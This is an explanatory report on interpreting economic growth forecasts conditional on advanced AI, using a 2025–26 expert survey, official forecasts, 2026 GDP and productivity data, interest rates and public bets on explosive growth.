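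We can't tell from past adoption rates which column is right, because no earlier technology made potential output double every year. AI might also help firms to install AI, which would speed up adoption in every column. Whether to use the first column or the last depends on whether the premise is AI that can do all work or AI that can do all reasoning. For AI that can do all reasoning, 4–5% a year, including ordinary growth, is a sensible central estimate. Growth could exceed 10% for a few years if firms automate quickly and can build the machines and data centres in time.

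## Read forecasts that are conditional on advanced AI

A forecast that the economy will grow 4–5% a year if AI can do all reasoning is conditional. If AI never gets that far, the forecast is neither right nor wrong. A finance ministry using the forecast also needs to know how likely the condition is, just as an insurer who knows that a flood would cost $10 million needs to know how likely a flood is before setting a premium.

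Readers often overlook the condition in a conditional forecast. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, report that economists expect the American economy to grow by 3.5% a year in the late 2040s if AI makes rapid progress by 2030. The same economists give such progress a 14% chance. Their unconditional forecast, which allows for every pace of progress, is 2.5%, so it would be wrong to report simply that economists expect 3.5% growth.

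A conditional forecast also doesn't isolate AI's effect on growth. A world with rapid AI progress would probably have more power stations and no war that cuts off the supply of chips, and both would help growth even without AI. Karger and colleagues give a similar warning about comparing their scenarios.

### The survey and its scenarios

Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy institutes, 38 superforecasters (people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments) and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average, and the experts earned $100 an hour. Everyone estimated the probability of each of three scenarios for AI progress, then forecast the economy under each one and overall.

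| By the end of 2030 | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | AI writes literature reviews like a capable PhD student | AI laboratories with human assistants quickly improve solar cells | AI does years of research in months or days |
| Software | Half of freelance jobs that take a person a day | Almost all freelance jobs that take up to five days | No human freelancer can do better |
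| Writing | Respectable short stories | Novels that a publisher would accept | Novels that could win a Pulitzer Prize |
| Management | Well-defined tasks of up to an hour | Projects lasting several days | Running a film studio like a highly competent chief executive |
| Robots | Load the dishwasher in some homes, slowly | Load it in any American home, as fast as most people | Do the dishes and fix the plumbing in any home, and do every task in advanced factories |

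A capability counts only if an AI system can do the task as reliably as the people who do it professionally, and for no more than they would earn in the same time. Most definitions of AGI don't specify reliability or cost. But the cost limit covers only computing, so a robot plumber with a million-dollar body could still meet it. And if AI costs exactly as much as a worker, a firm saves nothing by switching, although AI would probably become cheaper within a few years if the cost of its work keeps falling as fast as it has.

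Respondents were also told that the scenarios describe what AI can do, not how widely firms use it. Regulation, social norms or slow integration could keep firms from using these systems. Each respondent therefore had to forecast adoption separately, so two people who agree about what AI can do can reasonably give different growth rates.

Respondents estimated how likely a panel of experts at the end of 2030 would be to choose each scenario as the closest match to the world at that time, so the 14% is not quite the probability of AGI. The panel could choose the rapid scenario if AI fell a little short of it, and would have to choose it if AI had gone far beyond it. Before answering, respondents saw that an earlier group of experts had put the rapid scenario at 22.3%, which may have influenced them.

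### What the respondents expected

Most respondents expected a lot of progress in AI and little change in the economy. Economists gave a 61% chance to moderate or rapid progress, but their unconditional growth forecast was barely above the 2.4% the United States had averaged over the previous five years. The table shows the median answer in each group.

| | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
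|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of the rapid scenario | 10% | 15% | 10% | 19% |
| Growth a year, 2025–29, unconditional | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.4% |
| Growth a year, 2025–29, if rapid | 3.3% | 3.7% | 3.7% | 3.5% |
| Growth a year, 2045–49, unconditional | 2.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| Growth a year, 2045–49, if rapid | 3.5% | 5.3% | 4.0% | 4.5% |
| 80% range for 2045–49, if rapid | 1.0–7.0% | 2.3–9.3% | 1.0–7.0% | 2.5–7.1% |
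| Labour force participation in 2050, if rapid | 55.0% | 54.0% | 54.6% | 57.7% |

The economists' median probability for the rapid scenario is 10%, while their average is 14%, because some of them gave it a much higher probability. The paper's abstract gives growth of "around 4%" in the rapid scenario, a figure that combines forecasts from economists and AI experts.

The economy doubles in 20 years at the economists' figure of 3.5% annual growth, and in a little over 13 at the AI experts' 5.3%. According to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, the last decade in which the United States grew faster than 3.5% a year was 1992 to 2001.

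The labour force participation rate is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. It was about 62% in early 2026, so 55% would be a drop of 7 percentage points. Economists expect it to fall to 59.2% even if AI progress is slow, mainly because the population is ageing. The remaining 4.2 points equal about 11 million of the country's 270 million people aged 16 or over, which Karger and colleagues round down to 10 million lost jobs.

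Economists expect most of the gains to go to people who are already rich. In the rapid scenario, the wealthiest tenth of households own 80% of all wealth by 2050, up from 71% in 2023, and workers receive 45% of national income, down from 55%. GDP in 2050 is 25% higher than in the unconditional forecast, but median household income is only 7% higher ($100,000 against $93,175).

The sample is small and unusual. Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 economists and AI experts, and about 3% completed the survey. Only two of the 69 economists came from the group of well-known economists, such as Nobel laureates. Economists in North America and those with long careers were less likely to take part, so the researchers gave more weight to those who did. Without this adjustment, forecast growth in the rapid scenario would be 4.0% in the late 2040s instead of 3.5%, a change half as large as the one-point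 difference between the rapid and unconditional forecasts.

### Whether respondents took the rapid scenario literally

Cunningham considers the rapid scenario close to his own definition of AGI, under which he expects output to double roughly every year. He finds it hard to understand why economists who read the scenario would expect growth only 1.5 points higher than with slow progress, especially since AI would have another 20 years to improve after 2030.

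Some of the answers suggest that economists didn't fully imagine the scenario. In it, no paralegal, bookkeeper or call-centre worker can outperform AI, yet the median economist expects white-collar jobs to make up 20–21% of the labour force in 2050, about the same as today. The forecast for unemployment is only 6%. Economists also ranked occupations by expected job growth up to 2030, and the order hardly changed when they assumed rapid progress. Karger and colleagues suggest that respondents may have relied too much on the charts of past data shown next to each question.

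The written explanations also show that respondents who departed from the scenario mostly assumed faster progress in cognitive AI and slower progress in robots. The assumption about robots greatly affects a growth forecast because it brings back the bottleneck in physical work that the scenario largely removes.

The dates explain some of the low forecasts. The scenario describes AI at the end of 2030, but the earlier growth question covers the five years ending at the start of 2030. The 3.3% forecast therefore covers years before the AI in the scenario has to exist, and isn't evidence of what economists think that AI would do.

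The later question covers 2045 to 2049, and the survey has no growth question for the 15 years in between. Karger and colleagues join the two periods with a straight line to get their estimate for 2050. An economist who expected growth of 10% a year through the 2030s and 3.5% after that would give the same answers to both questions as one who expected the straight line, but would be forecasting an economy 87% larger by 2045. At least one economist reasoned this way, writing that if adoption peaked between 2040 and 2045, growth in the following five years would probably be much lower.

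Slow adoption and a physical bottleneck are enough to produce almost exactly the growth that economists forecast. Suppose, as in the earlier bottleneck calculation, that potential output doubles once, at the end of 2030, and that firms close 3.5% of the gap between actual and potential output each year. By the late 2040s, AI adds only about 1.4 percentage points to annual growth. Adding ordinary growth of 2% brings the total to about 3.4%.

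The economists' answers are reasonable if AI can do all reasoning but firms adopt it slowly. They are much harder to defend if AI can do all work, because slow adoption then only delays the boom. The rapid scenario is somewhere between these two cases. Its robots can do housework, plumbing and factory work, but it doesn't mention nursing, farming or construction, and having a capable robot in 2030 wouldn't mean that a hundred million had been built.

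Cunningham also considers a defence that some people have offered for the modest forecasts, which is that AGI could either raise or lower GDP, so a forecaster might expect little change on balance. He replies that such a forecaster should give a wide range, with a worse bad case than usual. Economists instead gave a better bad case for rapid AI progress. For the late 2040s, the median economist saw a 10% chance of growth below 0.4% a year overall, and a 10% chance of growth below 1.0% a year if progress was rapid.

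That is a good reply to the typical economist, but a few respondents did allow for catastrophes, and answers like theirs barely affect a median. One economist entered −100% as the bad case for 2050 in both the unconditional forecast and the rapid scenario, to account for a 10% risk of disaster. One superforecaster put the chance of human extinction at 40% if AGI is developed.

### Whether people disagree about AI or about its effects

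Cunningham concluded in a 2025 compendium of forecasts that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics". On this view, economists who expect low growth mostly think powerful AI is far away, and would change their forecasts if they expected it soon. Shenk similarly lists the question of which jobs AI can automate first among the causes of disagreement. Karger and colleagues tested the idea and reached the opposite conclusion.

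They measured how widely the growth forecasts were spread, using the variance (the average squared distance from the mean), and divided it into four parts. For economists' forecasts of growth in 2025–29, the results are:

| Source of the spread | Share |
|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% |
| Disagreement between economists about growth within a scenario | 16.1% |
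| Each economist's own uncertainty about which scenario will occur | 4.9% |
| Disagreement between economists about which scenario will occur | 0.3% |

Disagreement about AI's economic effects is about 50 times as large as disagreement about AI progress, and about 200 times as large for labour force participation in 2050. Most of the spread in growth forecasts, though, comes from individual economists' own uncertainty, which is large even when they are told which scenario to assume, rather than from disagreement between them.

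Another comparison in the paper supports this result. Economists who gave the rapid scenario a higher probability than the group's median had a median unconditional forecast of 2.6% growth for 2025–29, compared with 2.2% for the rest. If all the economists agreed on the chance of rapid progress, their growth forecasts would still differ almost as much as they do now.

There is a catch, however, because the size of the last part depends on how much difference economists think AI will make:

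Disagreement about AI progress = (difference in growth between scenarios)² × variance of the probabilities

The published figures imply that growth is about 1 percentage point higher under rapid AI progress than under the other two scenarios. They also imply that economists' probabilities for the rapid scenario typically differ from the average by about 8 percentage points. With a growth difference this small, raising the probability of rapid progress from 5% to 20% adds only about 0.15 percentage points to the overall growth forecast.

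Suppose economists expected 15% growth in the rapid scenario, which some growth models produce when adoption is fast. The difference between the scenarios would be 12.7 percentage points instead of 1, and its square would be about 170 times as large. With no other change, disagreement about AI progress would be roughly three times as large as disagreement about effects. The calculation by Karger and colleagues therefore shows only that AI progress matters little to the forecasts of people who already expect small effects.

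Economists given the same scenario may also disagree about what AI can do in it. One may read "rapid" as highly capable software with clumsy robots, and another as machines that can do almost anything. If they forecast 3% and 8% growth, the calculation counts the difference as a disagreement about economics. Karger and colleagues acknowledge this problem but think it is small, because the written explanations suggest that most people understood the scenarios similarly.

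Cunningham's compendium covers published forecasts that assume very different kinds of AI, and those differences explain much of the gap between the forecasts. The survey, by contrast, asked people to forecast from the same descriptions of AI, and the economists among them still disagreed. Arguments about how quickly firms would adopt AGI and what would remain scarce are therefore more likely to change economists' minds about growth than arguments about when AGI will arrive.

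### Weight the scenarios by probability

The average of several conditional forecasts is the sum of each forecast multiplied by the probability of its scenario. If a forecaster who expected 2.5% growth now sees a 14% chance of 3.3% growth, and still expects 2.5% otherwise, the average rises by 0.14 × 0.8, or 0.11 percentage points. If the same 14% chance is of 15% growth, the average rises by 0.14 × 12.5, or 1.75 points, which is more than 15 times as much.

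These sums slightly misuse the 2.5% forecast, which is unconditional and already includes the chance of rapid progress. They should start from expected growth without the rapid scenario. Economists gave slow progress a 38.6% chance and expected 2.0% growth in 2025–29 if it occurred, and gave moderate progress a 47.4% chance and expected 2.6%. The average of these two growth rates, weighted by probability, is 2.33%. Including the rapid scenario, with the remaining 14% probability and 3.3% growth, raises the average to 2.47%, which matches the economists' unconditional forecast of 2.5%. If growth in the rapid scenario were 15% instead, the average would be 4.1%.

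The table repeats the calculation for other probabilities, with 2.33% growth whenever progress is not rapid.

| Chance of rapid progress | Average growth if rapid means 3.3% | If it means 5.3% | If it means 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14% | 2.5% | 2.7% | 4.1% |
| 20% | 2.5% | 2.9% | 4.9% |
| 50% | 2.8% | 3.8% | 8.7% |

If you expect 3.3% growth under rapid progress, even a 50% chance of that progress raises average growth by only about half a point. If you expect 15%, each extra 10 percentage points of probability adds 1.3 points.

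The probability of rapid progress probably needs updating. Karger and colleagues compare their results with a February 2026 round of the LEAP panel, in which the median economist gave the rapid scenario a 20% chance, compared with 10% in their own survey. That panel's unconditional growth forecast for 2025–29 was still 2.5%, because a few more points of probability make almost no difference if rapid progress means 3% growth, as the table shows. Different people answered the two surveys, which may explain some of the increase. But many forecasters have since moved their dates for AGI earlier, so a ministry writing a forecast now should check the 14% before using it.

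Averaging growth rates also understates the expected size of the economy over long periods, because growth compounds. Suppose there is a 14% chance that the economy grows by 15% a year for ten years and an 86% chance that it grows by 2.33% a year. It ends up 4.05 times its original size in the first case and 1.26 times in the second. The probability-weighted average is 1.65 times the original size, but ten years of growth at the average rate of 4.1% would give only 1.49 times. A forecaster who needs the expected size should calculate the size in each scenario first and then take the weighted average.

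### Why a median can miss a boom

The survey's main results are medians, and a median can stay almost the same when a small chance of very fast growth is added. For example, an economist might give rapid progress a 14% chance and expect 15% growth if it happens and about 2.3% otherwise, with the range of uncertainty typical in the survey. Her median forecast would be about 2.6%. Changing the 15% to 30% would barely move that median, but it would raise her average from 4.1% to 6.2%.

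The survey takes a median twice. Each respondent gives a growth rate that the economy is as likely to exceed as to fall short of, and Karger and colleagues then report the middle respondent's answer. That figure doesn't show how high growth would be in a respondent's own best case, or how far some respondents are from the rest. The AI experts' median was 5.3%, but a quarter of them gave a central forecast of 10% growth or more for the late 2040s if progress is rapid.

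The data checks would not have caught a difference between someone's median and average. Karger and colleagues compared each person's unconditional forecast with the weighted average of their scenario forecasts, assuming that the mean and median are equal. They asked people to look again only if the difference was more than five times the unconditional forecast, so someone who forecast 2.5% overall could have had scenarios that averaged 14% and still passed. The charts that combine everyone's uncertainty also count any growth above 10% as 10%, which leaves out the outcomes that would raise an average most.

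One careless or extreme answer can't change a median much, and the median is a better guide than the average to what will usually happen. In this example, a government that planned its spending around average growth of 4.1% would have too little money 86% of the time. It should use the median to plan an ordinary budget, and the whole range to estimate how much revenue or debt it might have in an unusual future.

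### How official forecasters use AI scenarios

The International Monetary Fund ran a scenario exercise with Anton Korinek's research initiative at the University of Virginia. Its two scenarios both assume rapid progress in AI and differ only in the speed of adoption, so comparing them does not show how likely that progress is. Barhoumi and colleagues report that some people in the technology industry now consider it conservative to expect AGI, which they describe as a "drop-in worker", in eight to ten years.

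The IMF note uses "baseline" for the scenario in which firms adopt AI more slowly than in its other scenario, "runaway diffusion". In most official documents, a baseline is the forecast the institution considers most reasonable. A reader who took the note's baseline for the IMF's central forecast would be giving rapid AI progress a probability of 100%. Barhoumi and colleagues write that there is no single baseline for the future of AI.

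Their scenarios represent their own views and are not an official IMF forecast either. The IMF publishes its growth forecasts separately in the *World Economic Outlook*. Karger and colleagues compared the IMF's forecast for American growth in 2025–29 with eight others, including those of the Federal Reserve, the Congressional Budget Office and Goldman Sachs. Eight of the nine were between 1.9% and 2.1%, while the White House budget office forecast 2.8%.

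A growth forecast of about 2% matches what the surveyed economists expect if AI progress is slow, and they give slow progress only a 39% chance. Official forecasters who predict 2% may still have accounted for AI, because they may be more pessimistic about immigration or trade. A ministry that wants to add AI's effect to a 2% baseline therefore first has to find out how much of that effect the baseline already includes. If it includes none, moving to the economists' 2.5% would make the economy 10% larger after 20 years. If it already includes some, the ministry would count those gains twice.

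The gap is wider in the long run. For the late 2040s, the two official forecasts are 1.3% and 1.6%, while the economists' unconditional forecast is 2.5%. The Congressional Budget Office also expects labour force participation to stay at about 62% until 2050, compared with the economists' 58.3%. A budget office that adopted the economists' forecasts would have to plan for a larger economy in which fewer people pay tax on wages.

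Barhoumi and colleagues argue that governments should prepare policies that work in many different scenarios instead of predicting one. This makes sense for cheap measures that are useful in any case, such as collecting better data on how firms use AI, but it is less helpful for expensive measures that pay off only if AI progresses quickly. Suppose a programme costs $10 billion and would prevent $60 billion of losses in the rapid scenario but do nothing otherwise. It is worth the money only if that scenario is more than about 17% likely. The survey's average of 14% is below that threshold and the LEAP economists' 20% is above it, so the government has to choose a probability to decide whether to fund the programme.

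The survey also asked respondents whether they supported six policies, without asking them to assume any particular scenario. Nearly 72% of economists supported paying for workers to retrain, while only 14% supported a guaranteed government job for anyone who wants one, compared with 57% of the public. Some respondents wrote that a universal basic income would become inevitable if AI progressed rapidly. A government therefore shouldn't treat economists' opposition to a job guarantee as advice for a world in which AI can do most jobs.

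## Test the forecast against data and market prices

A forecaster can learn something about an AGI forecast before 2030. If AI were starting to replace workers across the economy, output per hour would grow faster and workers would probably receive a smaller share of income. Investors who expected this would already be trading on it.

The American economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2% in the second, according to official figures in the Bureau of Economic Analysis's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). This is within the 4–5% growth range that seems a sensible forecast for AI that can do all reasoning, but the match is a coincidence because AI still does only a small share of the economy's work.

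An annual rate shows how much the economy would grow if one quarter's pace lasted a year. Output rose by 1.1% during the third quarter itself (IANS, 2026, *US revises third-quarter growth up to 4.3 pc*). Annual rates also vary a lot from quarter to quarter, with rates of 4% in the second quarter of 2025 and 0.2% in the fourth (Brown, 2026, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*). Estimates collected in late November pointed to about 2.9% for the last quarter of 2026 (Chinn, 2026, *Upward Revision in GDP, “Core GDP”*).

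If quarterly growth typically differs from its average by 2 percentage points, it would take about 64 quarters, or 16 years, to be reasonably sure that AI had added half a point to growth. A rise from 2% to 10% would be obvious within a year, so GDP figures can confirm or rule out an AGI boom soon after its predicted date.

### Growth from building AI

A data centre adds to GDP when a company builds it, even if nobody uses it productively. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, estimates that AI-related investment added about 1.3 percentage points to recent American growth, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth* (2026). His estimate covers spending on building AI but does not measure what AI produces.

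Much of the equipment also comes from abroad. If a company spends $100 billion on imported servers, investment rises by $100 billion, but BEA subtracts $100 billion of imports because foreign factories made the servers, so the net effect on GDP is zero. Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) compares American investment in computers and software with imports of computers and chips, and finds that their contributions to third-quarter growth roughly cancelled out. The comparison leaves out the construction of data centres and power stations, which is mostly domestic and did add to growth.

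Kommersant's *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США* (2026), a Russian newspaper article, reports an estimate that imports of AI equipment took about 1.5 percentage points off American growth. Growth would not have been 1.5 points higher without those imports, because the investment in that equipment would also have been missing.

Consumer spending contributed much more, roughly 2.8 of the 4.3 percentage points of GDP growth. It grew at an annual rate of 4.2%, according to *美国三季度GDP增速大幅上修至4.3% AI投资成经济增长核心引擎* (Niu, 2026), and makes up about two-thirds of GDP. *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* (Baker, 2026) argues that consumption grew because share prices rose, largely because of AI. If so, hopes about AI raised growth more than spending on AI equipment did, and a fall in share prices could reverse the effect.

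Baker also finds signs of the physical bottlenecks that growth models predict. Businesses in several parts of the country report that they can't find construction workers, and construction other than data centres has been falling since the start of 2025. Prices for computers and related equipment rose at an annual rate of 13.1% in the third quarter, so some of the extra spending went to higher prices rather than more equipment.

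### Productivity and workers' share of income

Output per hour is a better measure of whether firms are getting more done with AI. In nonfarm businesses, it was 2.1% higher in the third quarter than a year earlier (US Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026, *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*).

Judging that figure requires an estimate of productivity growth without AI. One of the studies in Cunningham's compendium uses the Congressional Budget Office's projection of 1.5% a year. Growth of 2.1% is 0.6 percentage points above that baseline. If AI caused all of the difference, the result would fit the OECD's forecast of 0.4 to 0.9 points a year and fall well below Goldman Sachs's 1.5 points. But 2.1% is near the low end of the range of the past two years, so productivity growth has not sped up as AI has improved.

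AI's current share of work suggests a smaller effect. Korinek and colleagues estimate that AI performed 1.4% of all work in mid-2026. If AI made that work 35% more productive, the total productivity gain would be about 0.5%, spread over several years. The three scenarios from Korinek and colleagues diverge mostly after 2027, so a productivity figure for 2026 can't show which is right.

The income figures look more dramatic. *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that pay and benefits in the third quarter were 49.6% of gross domestic income, the total that everyone earns from producing GDP. It adds that 2026 may be the first year with a share below half since records began in 1929.

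Most models of AGI predict that workers' share of income will fall, but it can also fall without AI replacing anyone. Suppose workers receive 50 out of a total income of 100. If chip makers then earn an extra 1 because of the rush to build data centres, and pay stays the same, workers receive 50 out of 101, or 49.5%. BEA reports that company profits rose by $384 billion in the second quarter and $206 billion in the third, at annual rates. Together, these increases equal a little under 2% of the economy, more than enough to lower the share by this much. To find out whether AI is replacing workers, a forecaster would need to compare pay and employment in occupations where firms use AI heavily with those where they don't.

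The 49.6% labour share covers only employees, while broader measures also include part of what self-employed people earn. Korinek and colleagues use a labour share of 60% for an economy without AI, so anyone comparing the two figures could wrongly conclude that the labour share has collapsed.

### More code but fewer extra releases

Programming is the best place to look for AI's effect on output because programmers adopted AI early and their work leaves detailed records. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) follows more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It covers three generations of AI tools: autocomplete, agents that a developer supervises, and agents that work alone. The table shows the combined effect of adopting all three.

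| Stage of production | Output compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Commits rise by 180% but releases by only 30%. On a logarithmic scale, the gain in releases is about a quarter of the gain in commits and less than a tenth of the gain in lines of code. A forecaster who measured productivity by lines of code would conclude that programming had already been transformed.

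Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with the kind of bottleneck model that economists apply to the whole economy. Each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort, such as reviewing code or deciding what to release. The results fit an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, so extra code is a very poor substitute for that effort. In the earlier calculation for the whole economy, an elasticity that low limited the total gain from AI to 26%.

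In four large app stores, releases of new apps generally increased from mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the additional apps were poor or whether customers need more time to find them.

Developers chose when to adopt the tools, and those starting a busy project may be more likely to try one. To reduce this bias, the researchers compared each adopter with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. They also checked that ordinary programming tools did not produce the same results. Their data leave out most software that companies write for internal use, but Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found a similar bottleneck at 718 firms, where code reviews took longer and reviewers asked for more revisions after the firms adopted AI agents.

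The study is good evidence that AI's ability to do a task can far outpace its effect on output, but weaker evidence that the gap will last. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) reports that the effect on commits grew from 40% with autocomplete to 180% with all three tools, and that the researchers expect better AI to ease the later bottlenecks too. An AI that met a demanding definition of AGI would both write and review code. Releases starting to catch up with commits would be an early sign that AI can take over whole jobs.

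### The interest-rate test

Bond prices depend on what investors expect, while statistics describe the past. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2024), in *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*, argue that long-term real interest rates (rates after inflation) should rise if investors expect AI either to bring very fast growth or to kill everyone. In both cases people have less reason to save, because they expect either to be rich soon or to die before they can spend the money.

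The argument follows from the standard equation for saving. A saver gives up $1 of spending today to get 1 + r dollars next year, where r is the real interest rate. Next year's dollar is worth less to her if she is impatient (ρ), if her spending will have grown (g), or if she may not be alive (d, the yearly chance of catastrophe). A further number, θ, measures how quickly extra spending loses its value as she gets richer. She is willing to save a little more or a little less when:

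1 + r = (1 + ρ) × (1 + g)^θ / (1 − d), or roughly r = ρ + θg + d

The table sets impatience at 1% a year.

| What savers expect | Real rate if θ is 1 | Real rate if θ is 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% growth, no catastrophe | 3.0% | 5.1% |
| 4.5% growth, no catastrophe | 5.5% | 10.3% |
| 10% growth, no catastrophe | 11.1% | 22.2% |
| 2% growth, 5% yearly risk of catastrophe | 8.4% | 10.6% |

Korinek and Suh's growth model uses the same equation, which is why capital in it earns 40% a year.

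An expected boom can affect today's rates years before it starts. Suppose savers are certain that growth will be 2% until the end of 2030 and 10% afterwards. A ten-year bond bought at the end of 2026 covers four ordinary years and six years of boom. With θ at 1, its real rate should be 7.8%, or 4.8 points higher than without the boom. A five-year bond covers only one year of boom, so its rate should be 1.6 points higher. Comparing bonds that mature before and after the expected date is therefore a good way to separate an AGI boom from other causes of high rates.

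### What bond yields show

In 2023, low interest rates seemed to be evidence against early AGI. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) cited them to argue that investors saw little chance of transformative AGI within 20 years.

Interest rates have since risen, as the test predicts they would if investors came to expect AGI. Baker reports that the rate on ten-year US government bonds rose by about one percentage point in the year to October 2026, and that most people think AI spending caused most of the rise. If the real rate rose by the full point, and did so because investors began to price in the boom in the example, they would be giving that boom a probability of about 25% with θ at 1, or 15% with θ at 2. Both figures are much lower than the probability many AI forecasters now give to AGI by 2030, although those forecasters are mostly predicting what AI can do, not 10% growth.

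Even 15–25% is probably too high, because the rise has other possible causes. The ten-year rate is not adjusted for inflation, and Brown reports that consumer prices in October were 3.8% higher than a year earlier, so investors may want more compensation for rising prices. Baker suspects that investors expect the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, to keep short-term rates higher. AI companies that borrow heavily to build data centres also push up rates by competing for savings. A rise caused by this borrowing would be evidence of what the companies expect, but the savers who lend to them might not expect a boom.

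*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025), the most direct study of AI's effect on bonds, found the opposite movement in American yields around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. On average, long-term yields on ordinary government bonds, inflation-protected bonds and company bonds fell after a release and stayed lower for weeks. In the saving equation, lower yields mean that investors expected slower consumption growth, or thought that extreme outcomes such as extinction or enormous abundance had become less likely.

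That result is surprising, but it doesn't show that investors have dismissed AGI. A release changes prices only if it differs from what investors expected, so an impressive model can lower yields if investors expected a better one. There have been few major releases, and other economic news arrived in the same weeks. The models in the study are also much weaker than those of late 2026.

A more basic objection is that the saving equation treats everyone as one person who shares in the growth. If an accountant expects AI to cut her income by 5% a year, g is −5% for her, and she will want to save more even at a low rate. If enough people expect losses like hers, fear of AGI could push rates down. Uncertainty can also lower rates, because people save more when they can't predict their income. In a common version of the equation, with θ at 2, raising the typical yearly error in growth forecasts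 from almost nothing to 10 percentage points lowers the real rate by about 2 points. Andrews and Farboodi did not find that changes in uncertainty explained their results.

Investors may also be wrong. Supporters of the test reply that anyone who expects AGI sooner than other investors do can profit by betting that long-term bonds will fall in price. The trade pays off once other investors change their minds, which could be years before AGI arrives. But if that takes ten years, the trader may run out of money first, and if AI causes a catastrophe, the profit is worth nothing. Low rates are therefore moderate evidence that investors don't widely expect a boom, but only weak evidence about when AGI will arrive.

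### The bet on 15% growth

People who disagree about AI can also bet directly with each other. MacAskill's and Moll's sides have bet on whether American GDP per person will rise by 15% in a year by the end of 2033. They agreed on the terms in August 2026, and *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets them out in unusual detail.

The measure is BEA's quarterly series for real GDP per person, and only humans count as people. Growth counts from the previous peak, the highest level in any quarter up to one year earlier. Suppose output per person falls from 100 to 90 in a recession and recovers to 104 within a year. It has grown almost 16% from its low but is only 4% above its peak, so the fast-growth side does not win.

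The bet consists of three separate wagers at the same odds:

| Bets on fast growth | Bets against | Stakes |
|---|---|---|
| William MacAskill | Benjamin Moll | $10,000 against $40,000 |
| Samuel Albanie | Andrew Ho | $25,000 against $100,000 |
| Tom Cohen | Andrew Ho | $25,000 against $100,000 |

The terms also cover data revisions. The bet normally settles on the first BEA release that shows a qualifying quarter. If that release puts growth between 14.5% and 15.5%, the parties wait for BEA's third estimate, and later changes don't reopen the bet. This margin is wide enough for ordinary revisions. For example, BEA raised its growth estimate for the third quarter of 2026 from 3.4% to 4.3%, which changed the level of GDP by only about 0.2%.

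That revision also shows why a forecast needs someone to judge its result. President Donald Trump alleged that BEA had changed the figure deliberately and called for an investigation, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Calls for Probe After U.S. Q3 GDP Growth Revised to 4.3%* (2026). The bet provides for a neutral arbiter if the result is disputed or BEA stops publishing the series. The parties have not yet chosen one, and they may find it harder to agree once $240,000 depends on the choice.

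Payments rise with consumer prices, which protects the winner from inflation, but the money would still matter less to a winner who had become rich. The economist Bryan Caplan tried to solve this problem in an earlier bet with Matthew Barnett, described in *Explosive Growth Bet*. They tied the stakes to the S&P 500 share index because $2,000 would be trivial in 2043 if growth had exploded.

By November, a second-hand account of the bet differed from the original. EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026) gives stakes of $80,000 against $20,000 and lists Dwarkesh Patel and the economist Robin Hanson as participants. Others may have joined after August, but anyone scoring the original bet needs the original document.

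Traders on a public market seem to think a boom is less likely than the bet's odds of 20% imply. Robinhood's market *US real GDP growth in 2033* has a contract that pays $1 if growth that year is 6.1% or more, and it cost 9 cents in August 2026. Buyers have to wait more than seven years for the money, so if they want a return of 5% a year, the price implies a chance of about 13%. The contract's threshold is far below the bet's 15%, although a boom in an earlier year can also win the bet. As with the bet, the price probably understates the chance because money would matter less in a boom.

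### What a forecast needs to be scored

The bet works as a forecast because it specifies a measure, a threshold, a date and a way to settle disputes. The wager in Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* is looser. Karnofsky wins if it is "plausible" that world output reached a certain multiple of an earlier level, or that another listed condition was met. Caplan, one of the two bettors, decides what is plausible. That can work between people who trust each other, but nobody else could rely on his judgment.

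| | The 15% bet | Caplan and Karnofsky | "AGI by 2030" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure | Official US real GDP per person | Real world output, among others | None |
| Threshold | 15% above the previous peak | At least a fourfold rise in output, for that measure | Human level, with no agreed test |
| Date | End of 2033 | End of 2044 | Start or end of 2030 |
| Judge | BEA data, then a neutral arbiter | Caplan | None |

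"AGI by 2030" is too vague to score. It specifies only a date, and even that is ambiguous by a year, because "by 2030" could mean the start or the end of 2030. A more specific premise is that AI can do 80% of today's office tasks for less than the workers' pay. To score it, the forecaster would still have to add an exact date, such as 31 December 2030, publish a fixed list of tasks in advance and name the people who will grade the work.

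Scoring a forecast also requires a probability. One common method, the Brier score, squares the difference between the probability and the result, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives AGI by 2030 a 60% chance scores 0.16 if it arrives by then and 0.36 if it doesn't. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. A single result is weak evidence of skill, because events that a good forecaster gives a 60% chance will often not happen.

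Forecasts with earlier dates provide more results, and soon enough to be useful. AI's share of all work would be about 2%, 4% or 5% by the end of 2027 if it grew at the average pace of Korinek and colleagues' three scenarios. A ministry could assign a probability to each range of shares now, choose the survey that will measure AI's share, and revise its growth forecast when the results come in.
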